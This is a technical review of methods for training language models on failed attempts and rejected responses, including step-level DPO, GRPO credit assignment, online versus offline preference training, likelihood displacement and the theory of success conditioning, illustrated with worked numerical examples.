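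E[ Σ log π(step | problem and earlier steps) · exp(A/β) ]

This objective trains a model to copy the fine-tuned model's own steps, weighting each by its advantage A. At the optimum, each step's probability is proportional to π_sft(step) · exp(A/β), where π_sft is the fine-tuned model.

Suppose the model has written the baker's first two steps. With probability 0.8 it correctly halves 42, and from there it succeeds 87.5% of the time. With probability 0.2 it writes 24 instead, and from there it always fails. The average success rate is 0.7, as in the table, so the advantage is +0.175 for the correct step and −0.7 for the wrong one. With β = 0.3, the study's setting for GSM8K, the probability of the wrong step falls from 20% to about 1.3%.

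The proof makes several assumptions:

- Both steps in a pair follow the same earlier steps, and both come from the fine-tuned model.
- The advantages are exact.
- The labels are random, and a step is preferred with probability σ(difference in advantages).
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

The method doesn't satisfy most of these assumptions. Under the third, for example, the baker's correct step would win only 71% of its comparisons with the wrong one, but in practice a correct continuation always wins. The theorem therefore explains why step-level comparisons are sensible, but it doesn't predict how well they will work.

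A second theorem, adapted from Kumar and colleagues' analysis of critical states in control, gives a lower bound on the improvement over the fine-tuned model. The bound is higher when more steps have large advantages and lower when the estimates are too optimistic.

### Noisy estimates and memorized answers

Setlur and colleagues estimated each step's chance of success crudely, by sampling five continuations from it and scoring it 1 if any succeeded and 0 otherwise. In the baker example, the scores would almost always be 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. But when a step has a 20% chance of success, all five continuations fail about a third of the time, so the method often gives 0 to a step that could still lead to a correct answer.

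A more basic difficulty arises if the model has memorized its training problems. Setlur and colleagues studied this with GPT-2, a small language model, and a puzzle in which two paths lead from the center of a graph. The model must write out the path to a given endpoint. Only the first move is hard, because finding it requires tracing the path backward from the end. A model that has learned everything except the first move picks the right path on about half of new graphs.

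Per-step DPO lowered the test error sharply when it started from a model trained for 60 or 200 iterations, but after 580 iterations it did no better than further fine-tuning. By then the model had memorized the first move for each training graph, so its continuations succeeded and the estimates no longer showed that move to be a weakness. This suggests collecting failures early. In the main experiments, the model that generated solutions had trained for only two epochs.

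### What the extra signal costs

Per-step DPO needs 200 continuations per problem if each problem has eight wrong solutions of five steps each, with five continuations per step. For 8,000 problems, that is 1.6 million continuations. Generating the synthetic data took about $3,000 of OpenAI credits. Replicating all the experiments takes roughly 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs, which probably costs far more. The eightfold saving applies to synthetic problems, which may have been cheaper than the computation.

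The study's workshop version, *Learning to Reason by Failing*, described the method as offline reinforcement learning. That term fits the mathematics experiments loosely, because the model generates new attempts and continuations before training starts on a fixed dataset.

The method also depends on a verifier that checks only final answers. If GPT-4's answer is wrong, the verifier labels a learner's correct solution as a negative example. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that such errors would matter more on harder problems.

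The sampling takes much more compute when solutions are longer. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *InT* that it takes a prohibitive amount for modern reasoning models, whose attempts can run to hundreds of steps. In the failed attempts they examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

### Replacing the first wrong step

Yang and colleagues avoid the sampling by giving the model its failed attempt and a reference solution. The model compares the two, finds its first error and writes a replacement for that step. They tested the replacements on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 128 times in a row. From each starting point below, the model made 32 new attempts per problem.

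| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10% |
| Correct steps before the first error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Same steps, then the original error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Same steps, then a replacement | 80 | 1.56% |
| Same steps, then a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |

Removing the error made almost no difference, presumably because the model soon made another one. On problems this hard, locating the error in an attempt helps little without showing what to do instead, and most of that information came from the reference solution. The approach resembles DAgger, with the model itself, aided by the reference solution, as the expert.

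Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct early steps followed by the replacement. This makes the replacement more likely without explicitly penalizing the error. After further reinforcement learning, the model scored nearly 14% higher than the original on a benchmark of olympiad problems.

### Sparing the correct beginning

Other recent work keeps the penalty but changes which tokens receive it. GRPO, which compares several attempts at one problem, normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) multiplies the penalty on correct steps inside wrong answers by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A coefficient of 1 keeps the full penalty, 0 removes it, and a negative value makes training encourage those steps.

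*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) locates the first error in a failed attempt with a *process reward model*, a separate model trained to score individual steps. It treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct.

Their method, VPPO, gives those early steps a partial reward of 0.5. Suppose the model attempts the baker's problem four times, succeeding once and making the same mistake at step 3 in the other three. Without GRPO's usual rescaling, and with steps of equal length, the advantages are:

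| Part of the attempt | GRPO | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| Wrong solutions, steps 1–2 | −0.25 | +0.1 |
| Wrong solutions, steps 3–5 | −0.25 | −0.4 |

Liu and colleagues compared VPPO with GRPO and with an older method that averages the step scores into one reward for the whole attempt. These are average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Averaged step scores | VPPO |
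|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO's gains over GRPO are small but consistent. Training with the averaged scores produced worse models than GRPO did, so step-level information helped only when it changed which steps received credit.

As a side effect, rewarding correct steps taught the models to split their reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues reduced this splitting by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error.

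They also argue that many failed attempts start correctly and go wrong later. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 of its initial attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of one of them. But it got 32 new tries from each beginning, up to about 1,000 per problem, so some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts. When Yang and colleagues gave each starting point the same number of tries, correct beginnings did not help, though their problems were probably harder.

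In tasks that use software tools, the location of an error is sometimes obvious. The training recipe in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) applies a small penalty to only the tokens of a step whose tool call produced an error. The final success or failure still determines the credit for all other tokens.

### Why uniform penalties can still work

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that GRPO works as well as it does, despite penalizing good and bad steps alike, because the undeserved penalties largely cancel out. In the baker example, "4 × 12 = 48" appears in all four attempts, so its total push is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. The wrong third step appears only in the three failures and gets −0.75, while the correct one appears only in the success and gets +0.75. Comparing whole attempts thus roughly assigns credit to individual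 steps without step labels.

To test the idea, Cheng and colleagues measured how each token's probability changed in a single update. Nearly half of the tokens moved opposite to the direction their attempt's label implied. They also estimated each token's value by sampling continuations. In both successful and failed attempts, tokens that became more likely had higher estimated values than those that became less likely.

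Cancellation works best when an update includes both right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Keeping these attempts together and balancing successes against failures improved training at several model sizes. But cancellation is incomplete. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO's penalties can keep the probability of correct answers from rising, or even lower it. The effect is stronger when wrong responses closely resemble correct ones, according to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025).

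### Penalizing only some tokens

A model that makes only one attempt per problem gets no such cancellation within a problem. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* that an important function of GRPO's groups is to prevent false penalties. They replace the groups with *negative token filtering*, which leaves a token in a failed attempt unpenalized if the model was confident about it. With it, single-attempt training performed about as well as group-based methods on reasoning and better on agent tasks.

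The case for filtering is that only a few tokens affect the outcome much. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures a token's importance by its *forking value*, the variance in the chance of success across the tokens the model might have written there. If we treat the baker's third step as a single token, its forking value is 0.8 × 0.175² + 0.2 × 0.7² ≈ 0.12. The variance of the final reward at that point is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so this choice accounts for more than half of it. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, most tokens had negligible forking values. The exceptions tended to have high *entropy*, meaning the model was unsure what to write next.

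*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such filtering can go. In failed attempts at computer-terminal tasks, 72% of the marked errors were among the top fifth of tokens by entropy. The researchers then trained models, penalizing only the highest-entropy tokens in each failed attempt. The mathematics column is for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the other two are for a 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems with Python.

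| Share of tokens penalized | Best accuracy, mathematics | Best accuracy, with Python | Python calls per attempt, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 3.30 |
| 90% | 37.9% | 39.4% | 3.72 |
| 20% | 37.0% | 32.2% | 0.03 |
| 0% | – | 13.1% | 0.00 |

Exempting the most predictable tenth of the tokens from penalties helped slightly, though the gain could be chance. Exempting 80% made little difference in mathematics, where that run was shorter, but in the Python experiment the model almost entirely stopped using the tool. This is surprising if most errors are in the remaining 20%. One possible reason is that the penalties also balance the rewards. Hu and colleagues set the advantages so that successes and failures carry equal total weight, so removing most of the penalties leaves an update that mainly reinforces whatever the successful attempts contain.

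## Preference training with and without a push against bad responses

Developers can check whether an answer in mathematics is wrong, but there is usually no such check for a summary or a piece of advice. They instead ask people or a strong model to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The "failure" in these data is the response that was not picked, which may still be decent.

In early 2024, researchers disagreed about how to train on preference comparisons. Some considered reinforcement learning essential, while others got good results with DPO or by fine-tuning on only the preferred responses. Tajwar and colleagues pointed out that these methods differ both in whether the model trains on fresh samples from its current version and in whether training has a negative gradient, which pushes down the probability of bad responses. Their models are long out of date, but they varied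 the two factors independently, so their design separates the effect of the data's source from the effect of how training uses the data.

### Sorting the training methods

| Method | What it does | Fresh samples | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Raises or lowers each new sample's probability according to its reward, one update per sample | Yes | Yes |
| PPO | Does the same, but can reuse each sample for several updates | Yes | Yes |
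| DPO | Contrasts the two responses in each recorded pair | No | Yes |
| Online best-of-N | Samples N responses and copies the best | Yes | No |
| Offline best-of-N | Copies the best of N responses from the starting model | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | Copies the winner of each recorded pair | No | No |

Reward-weighted regression, which gives poor responses less weight instead of pushing against them, can use either fresh or recorded samples.

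The methods with fresh samples score each new response with a reward model fitted to the recorded comparisons. DPO can also use fresh samples. The current model generates several responses, the reward model ranks them, and a high-ranked and a low-ranked response form a new pair. This method, called *online DPO*, combines fresh samples with a push against bad responses.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

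Tajwar and colleagues explain the two features using two measures of the distance between a model p and an ideal policy q. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(q ‖ p), which averages over the ideal policy's responses. This objective is *mode-covering* because the loss is large if the model assigns very low probability to any of them. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples minimizes KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the model's own responses. This objective is *mode-seeking* because it penalizes the model for writing bad responses, but only slightly for leaving out one of several good ones.

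Suppose there are three possible responses, and the model has one adjustable parameter for each. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes a response's parameter by

- η (q − p) under the mode-covering objective
- η p [ log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q) ] under the mode-seeking one

With invented starting probabilities and η = 1, a single step gives:

| Response | Ideal policy | Starting model | After a mode-covering step | After a mode-seeking step |
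|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 45% | 30% | 41% | 49% |
| B (good) | 45% | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| C (bad) | 10% | 60% | 43% | 37% |

The mode-covering step raises B's parameter most, because B is furthest below its target. The mode-seeking step favors A, which the model already writes more often, and cuts C faster than the mode-covering step does. With enough steps both would reach the ideal policy, but training usually stops well before that. After one step, the mode-seeking model writes a good response 63% of the time and the mode-covering model 57%.

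The theoretical result for DPO is weaker. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for any model, some rejected responses exist for which training with the negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses at least as fast as training without it. The rejected responses in an actual dataset may not have this property.

### When each feature helped

The simplest experiment used a tiny transformer that wrote strings of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reward was the average of the tokens' scores, with a maximum of 1. The highest-scoring token was token 70 in one version and token 20 in another. The starting model was roughly eight times as likely to write token 20 as token 70.

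When the goal was token 70, offline IPO, a relative of DPO, reached a reward of 0.82. Reward-weighted regression on fresh samples reached 0.88, and PPO and online IPO, which use both fresh samples and a negative gradient, reached 0.92. When the goal was token 20, stale samples did much less harm and the negative gradient gave a smaller advantage.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested offline best-of-N with an extra loss term that lowers the probability of the samples that weren't the best. This improved the results considerably for both goals. Because the data stayed the same, it is their cleanest evidence that the push itself helps. They had to switch the term off for samples that were already improbable, or the loss could fall without limit.

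They next trained a language model to write responses as short as possible, starting from an average of 203 tokens. In a second version of the task, they truncated 95% of the recorded responses, mostly to short lengths, so that the data looked little like the model's own output.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Final length | Final length, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | Yes | 1.0 | 11.8 |
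| Reward-weighted regression | Yes | No | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On the original data, offline DPO did as well as online DPO, though it took 1.3 hours instead of 0.4. Fresh samples improved DPO's final result only on the altered data. PPO uses fresh samples and pushes against bad responses, but it still did worse than offline DPO. The choice of loss therefore matters beyond these two features, although PPO's results varied widely. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses was clearly worse than DPO in both versions. When the goal was instead a length near 203, which the model already produced, all the methods did about equally well.

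The larger experiments used AlpacaFarm, where a reward model replaces human judges, and UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several strong models. On AlpacaFarm, a 1.4-billion-parameter model ended with a lower reward when its samples were staler. DPO improved on the starting model much more than fine-tuning on preferred responses did, both on AlpacaFarm and with a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

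Tajwar and colleagues conclude that both features help most when the best responses are unlikely under the starting model, and that supervised training can be enough when they are likely. Only the artificial tasks test this directly, because the best response to an ordinary prompt is unknown. But real preference data may often resemble the case where the best responses are unlikely, because raters tend to prefer longer responses than the starting model writes.

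### Why unjudged samples can help

It is odd that fresh samples help at all, because no person has judged them and the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons that offline DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing the data through a reward model can lose information about human preferences but can't add any. They also prove that in the ideal case, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training reaches the exact optimum, optimizing against the reward model gives the same policy as training on the comparisons directly.

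They prove a similar result about SPIN, which treats demonstrations as good examples and the model's own outputs as bad ones. With a linear loss and fresh samples at each update, the bad examples cancel out on average, which leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SPIN's actual loss isn't linear, so the bad examples may still help, but any benefit has to come from the shape of the loss or from samples generated by an earlier version of the model.

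#### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trace the advantage of online methods to responses missing from the data in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose the reference model writes two responses, X and Y, half the time each, and never writes a third, Z. The best policy would write X 60% of the time and Y 40%. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of X's probability to Y's, which is 1.5 for this policy. A policy that writes X 57% of the time, Y 38% and Z 5% has the same ratio and therefore the same loss, as does one that writes X 6% of the time, Y 4% and Z 90%, even if Z is gibberish.

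Online methods usually subtract a penalty from the reward, KL(π ‖ π_ref), for moving away from the reference model, and estimate it from the current model's samples. If the model starts writing responses that the reference model rarely writes, the penalty rises sharply. DPO is derived from an objective with the same penalty, but during training the penalty affects only the recorded responses.

Song and colleagues express this as two bounds. In both, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to a coverage coefficient times √ε, where ε is the error of the learned reward on the recorded responses. For DPO, the coefficient must bound π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every response under every possible policy, so it is infinite if the reference model gives some response zero probability. For online methods, it must bound this ratio only for policies that stay fairly close to the reference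 model.

To test the argument, they built a method called HyPO. It trains on recorded pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh samples only to estimate the penalty. No person or reward model scores those samples. On a summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

| Model size | DPO, win rate | HyPO, win rate | DPO, distance from reference | HyPO, distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
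| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Fresh samples therefore raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points, even without labels. The gain for the smaller model is less certain, since each win rate had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points over three runs. HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's, so coverage probably explains only part of the online advantage.

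#### Judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation. Recognizing a good summary is often easier than writing one, so a reward model may learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of comparisons. Training against that reward model then narrows the search to policies that are good by some simple rule. On this view, training on fresh samples uses more computation to improve the writing, without adding any information about what people want.

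The main experiment compared offline and online DPO on summarization, with the same starting model, loss and number of updates. For each prompt, the online version sampled 25 summaries and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, whatever share of the comparisons was used for training. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons.

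They then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, though it should have if extra samples merely made optimization easier. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases:

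- With two-word summaries, online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- When the reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary, online DPO brought no improvement. To judge well by this measure, a reward model would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it.

The two-word test doesn't distinguish this explanation from the coverage argument. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the data cover them better, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. The word-overlap test is more convincing because it changes the reward without shortening the summaries.

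Both explanations also suggest that a model's own bad responses are useful, because they show when the model is producing responses unlike those in the comparisons and let a reward model correct the policy's current mistakes.

### When the preferred response loses probability

DPO can reduce its loss while making both the preferred and the rejected response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability has to go to other responses, some of which can be much worse.

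They demonstrated this in a very simple setting, where a model reads a statement and answers in one token whether it agrees. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
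| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The drop is harmless when probability only moves from "Yes" to "yes". But when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, probability often moved to answers with the opposite meaning.

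A simplified example shows how this happens. A language model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token. Suppose these vectors had only one dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −1.5, No at −1 and Yes at +1. To favor No over Never, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of No minus Never, which is +0.5. A step of that size changes the scores by −0.75 for Never, −0.5 for No and +0.5 for Yes. No gains on Never, as intended, but Yes gains on both.

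Razin and colleagues extend the analysis to longer responses and find that the preferred response tends to lose probability when the model represents the two responses similarly. As a result, when they used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop.

Similarity between the two responses in a pair may explain a difference in Tajwar and colleagues' results. On AlpacaFarm, where both responses came from the same small model, DPO made both less likely. On UltraFeedback, where a pair might combine a GPT-4 response with a GPT-3.5 one, the preferred response became more likely. Model size also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. If similarity is the cause, sampling both responses from the current model would probably make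 the problem worse by producing more pairs that are too alike. Training against responses that are nearly correct would be especially risky.

Preferred responses can also lose probability because the model already overrates them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 analysis of single DPO updates, shows that an update raises a response's probability only if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies. If a response wins 70% of the time and the model implies 80%, its probability correctly falls.

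A drop in the probability of preferred responses can even be desirable when the best response isn't in the dataset. In a synthetic experiment with 100 possible responses, Song and colleagues trained DPO on comparisons among only 50 of them. The responses shared features, so the comparisons carried information about the other 50. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not among the 50 it trained on. In a second experiment, the responses had no features in common. DPO still made the unseen responses more likely on average, but the comparisons carried no information about which of them were good. *AIPO* (2024) also reports a model that improved while both the preferred and the rejected responses lost probability.

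### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy is to reward the model directly for keeping the preferred response likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use the loss

L = L_DPO − α log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|

where |y⁺| is the length of the preferred response and α sets the strength of the new term. This is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on the winners.

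They tested it on GSM8K with Llama 2 70B. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and they paired correct solutions with wrong ones. They also added the dataset's own solution to the correct ones, so that problems the model never solved could still be used. The results after one round were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
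| Fine-tuning on the correct solutions from the pairs | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the correct solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

The methods in the third and last rows both copy correct solutions, but only one also pushes against wrong ones, so the difference of almost 8 points between them shows what the wrong solutions added. Without the likelihood term, however, DPO did worse than training that ignored the wrong solutions. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that ordinary DPO on wrong solutions gave no improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

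Changes in probability during training suggest why fine-tuning on correct solutions alone wasn't enough. It made wrong solutions more likely too, by almost as much, presumably because they share so much wording and format with correct ones. Tajwar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned on preferred responses. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely.

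Fresh samples also helped here. A second round, with new solutions from the improved model, raised accuracy to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%. Accuracy leveled off at 81.6% in the fourth round.

The remedy is still used in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which reports better results with this loss than with DPO. But it isn't always enough. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it worked less well than removing pairs with similar responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how DPO measures distance from the reference model. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described likelihood displacement as a critical problem for methods of this type.

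### Pairs from the model itself and from other models

*DCRM* (2025) distinguishes preference pairs in which one model wrote both responses from pairs in which the responses came from different sources. In some pairs of the second kind, the stronger model's response is automatically labeled as preferred. Such pairs can teach the learner to imitate the stronger model's style, whether or not its response is better.

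*P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO learns little from a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the reference model gives a short answer a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and training raises it to 10⁻²⁰. The model will still practically never give that answer. But with β = 0.1 and no change in the rejected response's probability, the margin in the DPO loss is already 4.6. This cuts the pair's weight in further updates from 0.5 to 0.01, so training on the pair nearly stops.

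*CroCo* (2026) compared preference training on a model's own responses with preference training on another model's, across languages. When the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM was trained with DPO on its own pairs, it improved on the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs from another model, aya-3B, and everything else unchanged, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. DPO on aya-3B's responses still beat supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses, so contrasting good and bad responses had some value even when EuroLLM hadn't written them. The paper concludes that the source of the data matters here, not its quality. That may be too strong, because aya-3B is a smaller model and its preferred responses may have been worse.

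Developers can collect a model's own responses once, before preference training, instead of sampling throughout. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for research tasks that was trained this way. A fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and the developers paired its two best attempts with its two worst, then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs, about 21,000 in total. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a further compromise, in which developers mix one such batch with existing preference data so that a judge doesn't have to score new responses throughout training.

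## A proof of when contrast with failures beats training on successes

Pang and colleagues got good results by training a model against wrong solutions while also having it copy correct ones, but experiments on a few models can't show when training against failures should help. In 2026, researchers worked this out for an idealized case with unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. Success-only training comes first here because it is the baseline for comparison.

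### The success-conditioned policy

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes success-only training for a model that copies its successes perfectly. Suppose the starting model, or base model, has three possible replies to a request for advice. People differ, so the same reply helps some of them and not others. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of writing reply y, Q(y) the share of people it helps, and V the average success rate. Copying the successes perfectly means writing each reply as often as it occurs among them, which by Bayes' rule is

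π₊(y) = π₀(y) · Q(y) / V

Each reply's probability is multiplied by its success rate and divided by the average success rate. Here are some invented numbers:

| Reply | Base probability | Success rate | Product | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |

The products sum to V = 0.45. After training, the average success rate is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54.

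The formula gives a new average success rate of Σ π₀Q²/V, which is the mean of the squared success rates divided by V. The mean of a square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the new average is (V² + Var)/V = V + Var/V, a gain of Var/V. In the example, the variance is 0.0405, so the gain is 0.0405/0.45 = 0.09.

Success-only training therefore can't lower the average, but it achieves little when the options succeed at similar rates. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the base model picks each equally often. Training raises the average from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. The formula also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare reply. Even if the reply always succeeds, its probability is only multiplied by 1/V, and a reply that the base model never writes stays at zero probability.

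Russo proves that the update is the best possible within a certain distance of the base model. The distance is the χ² divergence, Σ (π − π₀)²/π₀, so raising the probability of a rare reply adds more distance than raising that of a common reply by the same amount. In the example, the distance is 0.04/0.6 + 0.01/0.3 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.2, which is also the relative gain, 0.09/0.45. The two are always equal, so a developer could estimate the improvement from how far the model moved, without collecting new attempts. In tasks with several decisions, the success rate from each state rises by at least this fraction.

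If the model collects fresh attempts before every update, training only on successes gives the same average update as REINFORCE, apart from the step size. The negative weight that REINFORCE usually gives to failures changes only the noise in the updates, not their average direction. Training explicitly against failures can matter more when the model reuses a batch of attempts for several updates.

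### Repeating the update

Russo left open whether repeated rounds of success-only training reach the best policy. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that they reach the best policy among those that use only actions the base model sometimes takes. In the three-reply example, the average success rate rises to 63% after two rounds, 81% after five and 89% after ten, approaching the 90% achieved by always writing C. For a single decision, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, but the constant becomes very large if the second-best option is almost as good as the best.

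Success-only training can thus reach C without penalizing A directly, but it needs many rounds of sampling. The practical question is therefore whether using failures lets a model improve more from a single batch.

### Adding a contrast

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, answer this for a loss that combines the two kinds of training. Leaving out the prompt, the plain form is

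L = E[ max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)) ] − λ E[ log π(y⁺) ]

Here y⁺ is a random success and y⁻ a random failure, both from the base model. The first term increases the log probability of the success relative to that of the failure until the difference exceeds the margin δ, and then has no further effect. With a margin of 2, this happens once the success is about seven times as likely as the failure. The second term trains only on successes, with weight λ, like the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO.

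The other form replaces log π in the first term with log(π/π₀), so the margin applies to how much the model has changed since the start. Replacing the sharp corner at zero with a smooth curve turns this into DPO with a margin and a likelihood term.

Because outcomes partly depend on chance, the worse option succeeds and the better one fails in some pairs. In the example, pairs in which C succeeds and A fails are 21 times as common as the reverse.

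### What a large margin achieves

For single decisions, Sarangi and Sinha prove that both forms beat success-only training if the margin and the weight are large enough, unless every reply that ever succeeds does so at the same rate. At that point the two forms produce the same policy. If every reply succeeds at least occasionally, it is

π(y) = π₊(y) + ( π₊(y) − π₋(y) ) / λ

where π₋ gives each reply's share of the failures. The gain over success-only training is Var/(λV(1 − V)), or about 0.164/λ in the example. With a margin of 4.2, which is enough for every row, the results are:

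| Weight on successes, λ | A | B | C | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 40% | 40% | 20% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 21.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 49.1% | 29.1% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 58.2% | 38.2% | 70.4% |

The weight on successes must be "large enough" for the formula to hold, which here means above about 0.91, because a lower weight would make A's probability negative. Above that threshold, increasing the weight reduces the gain.

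The formula also shows where the gain comes from. The base model's replies are a mixture of successes and failures, π₀ = Vπ₊ + (1 − V)π₋, so the distribution of failures can be worked out by subtraction from the base model, its successes and its success rate. Moving away from the failures is therefore the same as moving further from the base model in the direction of the successes. Sarangi and Sinha similarly prove that the combined loss takes the same kind of step as success-only training, but with a larger permitted χ² distance.

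In this idealized case, the failures justify a bigger step but add no new information about the model's mistakes. A second round of success-only training would reach 63.3%, slightly better than the contrast at λ = 2, but it would require a new batch of attempts.

The theorem also gives no advantage to contrast when a given response always succeeds or always fails, as when a program checks answers in mathematics. Copying the successes perfectly then gives a success rate of 100%, which the failures can't improve. Sarangi and Sinha acknowledge this. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain why wrong solutions helped the mathematics models of Setlur and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues. The explanation must involve something the theory leaves out, such as how training on some problems carries over to others. Another candidate is Pang and colleagues' observation that copying correct solutions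 also made wrong ones more likely, since a perfect learner wouldn't have that problem.

### Small margins and the choice of form

With a small margin, adding failures can make the model worse. Suppose there are only two replies, which succeed 80% and 20% of the time, and the base model already writes the better one 90% of the time. The contrast rows below use no weight on successes.

| Training | Probability of the better reply | Average success |
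|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74.0% |
| Successes only | 97.3% | 78.4% |
| Plain contrast, margin 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% |
| Contrast relative to base, margin 1 | 96.1% | 77.6% |
| Plain contrast, margin 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% |
| Contrast relative to base, margin 4 | 99.8% | 79.9% |

With a margin of 1, a pair stops affecting training once the success is about 2.7 times as likely as the failure. The base model already writes the better reply nine times as often as the worse one, so pairs in which the better reply succeeded and the worse one failed have no effect. The few pairs with the opposite outcome keep lowering the ratio until it reaches 2.7. Even with a small weight λ on successes, the plain form still performs worse than the base model if λ is under about 0.26.

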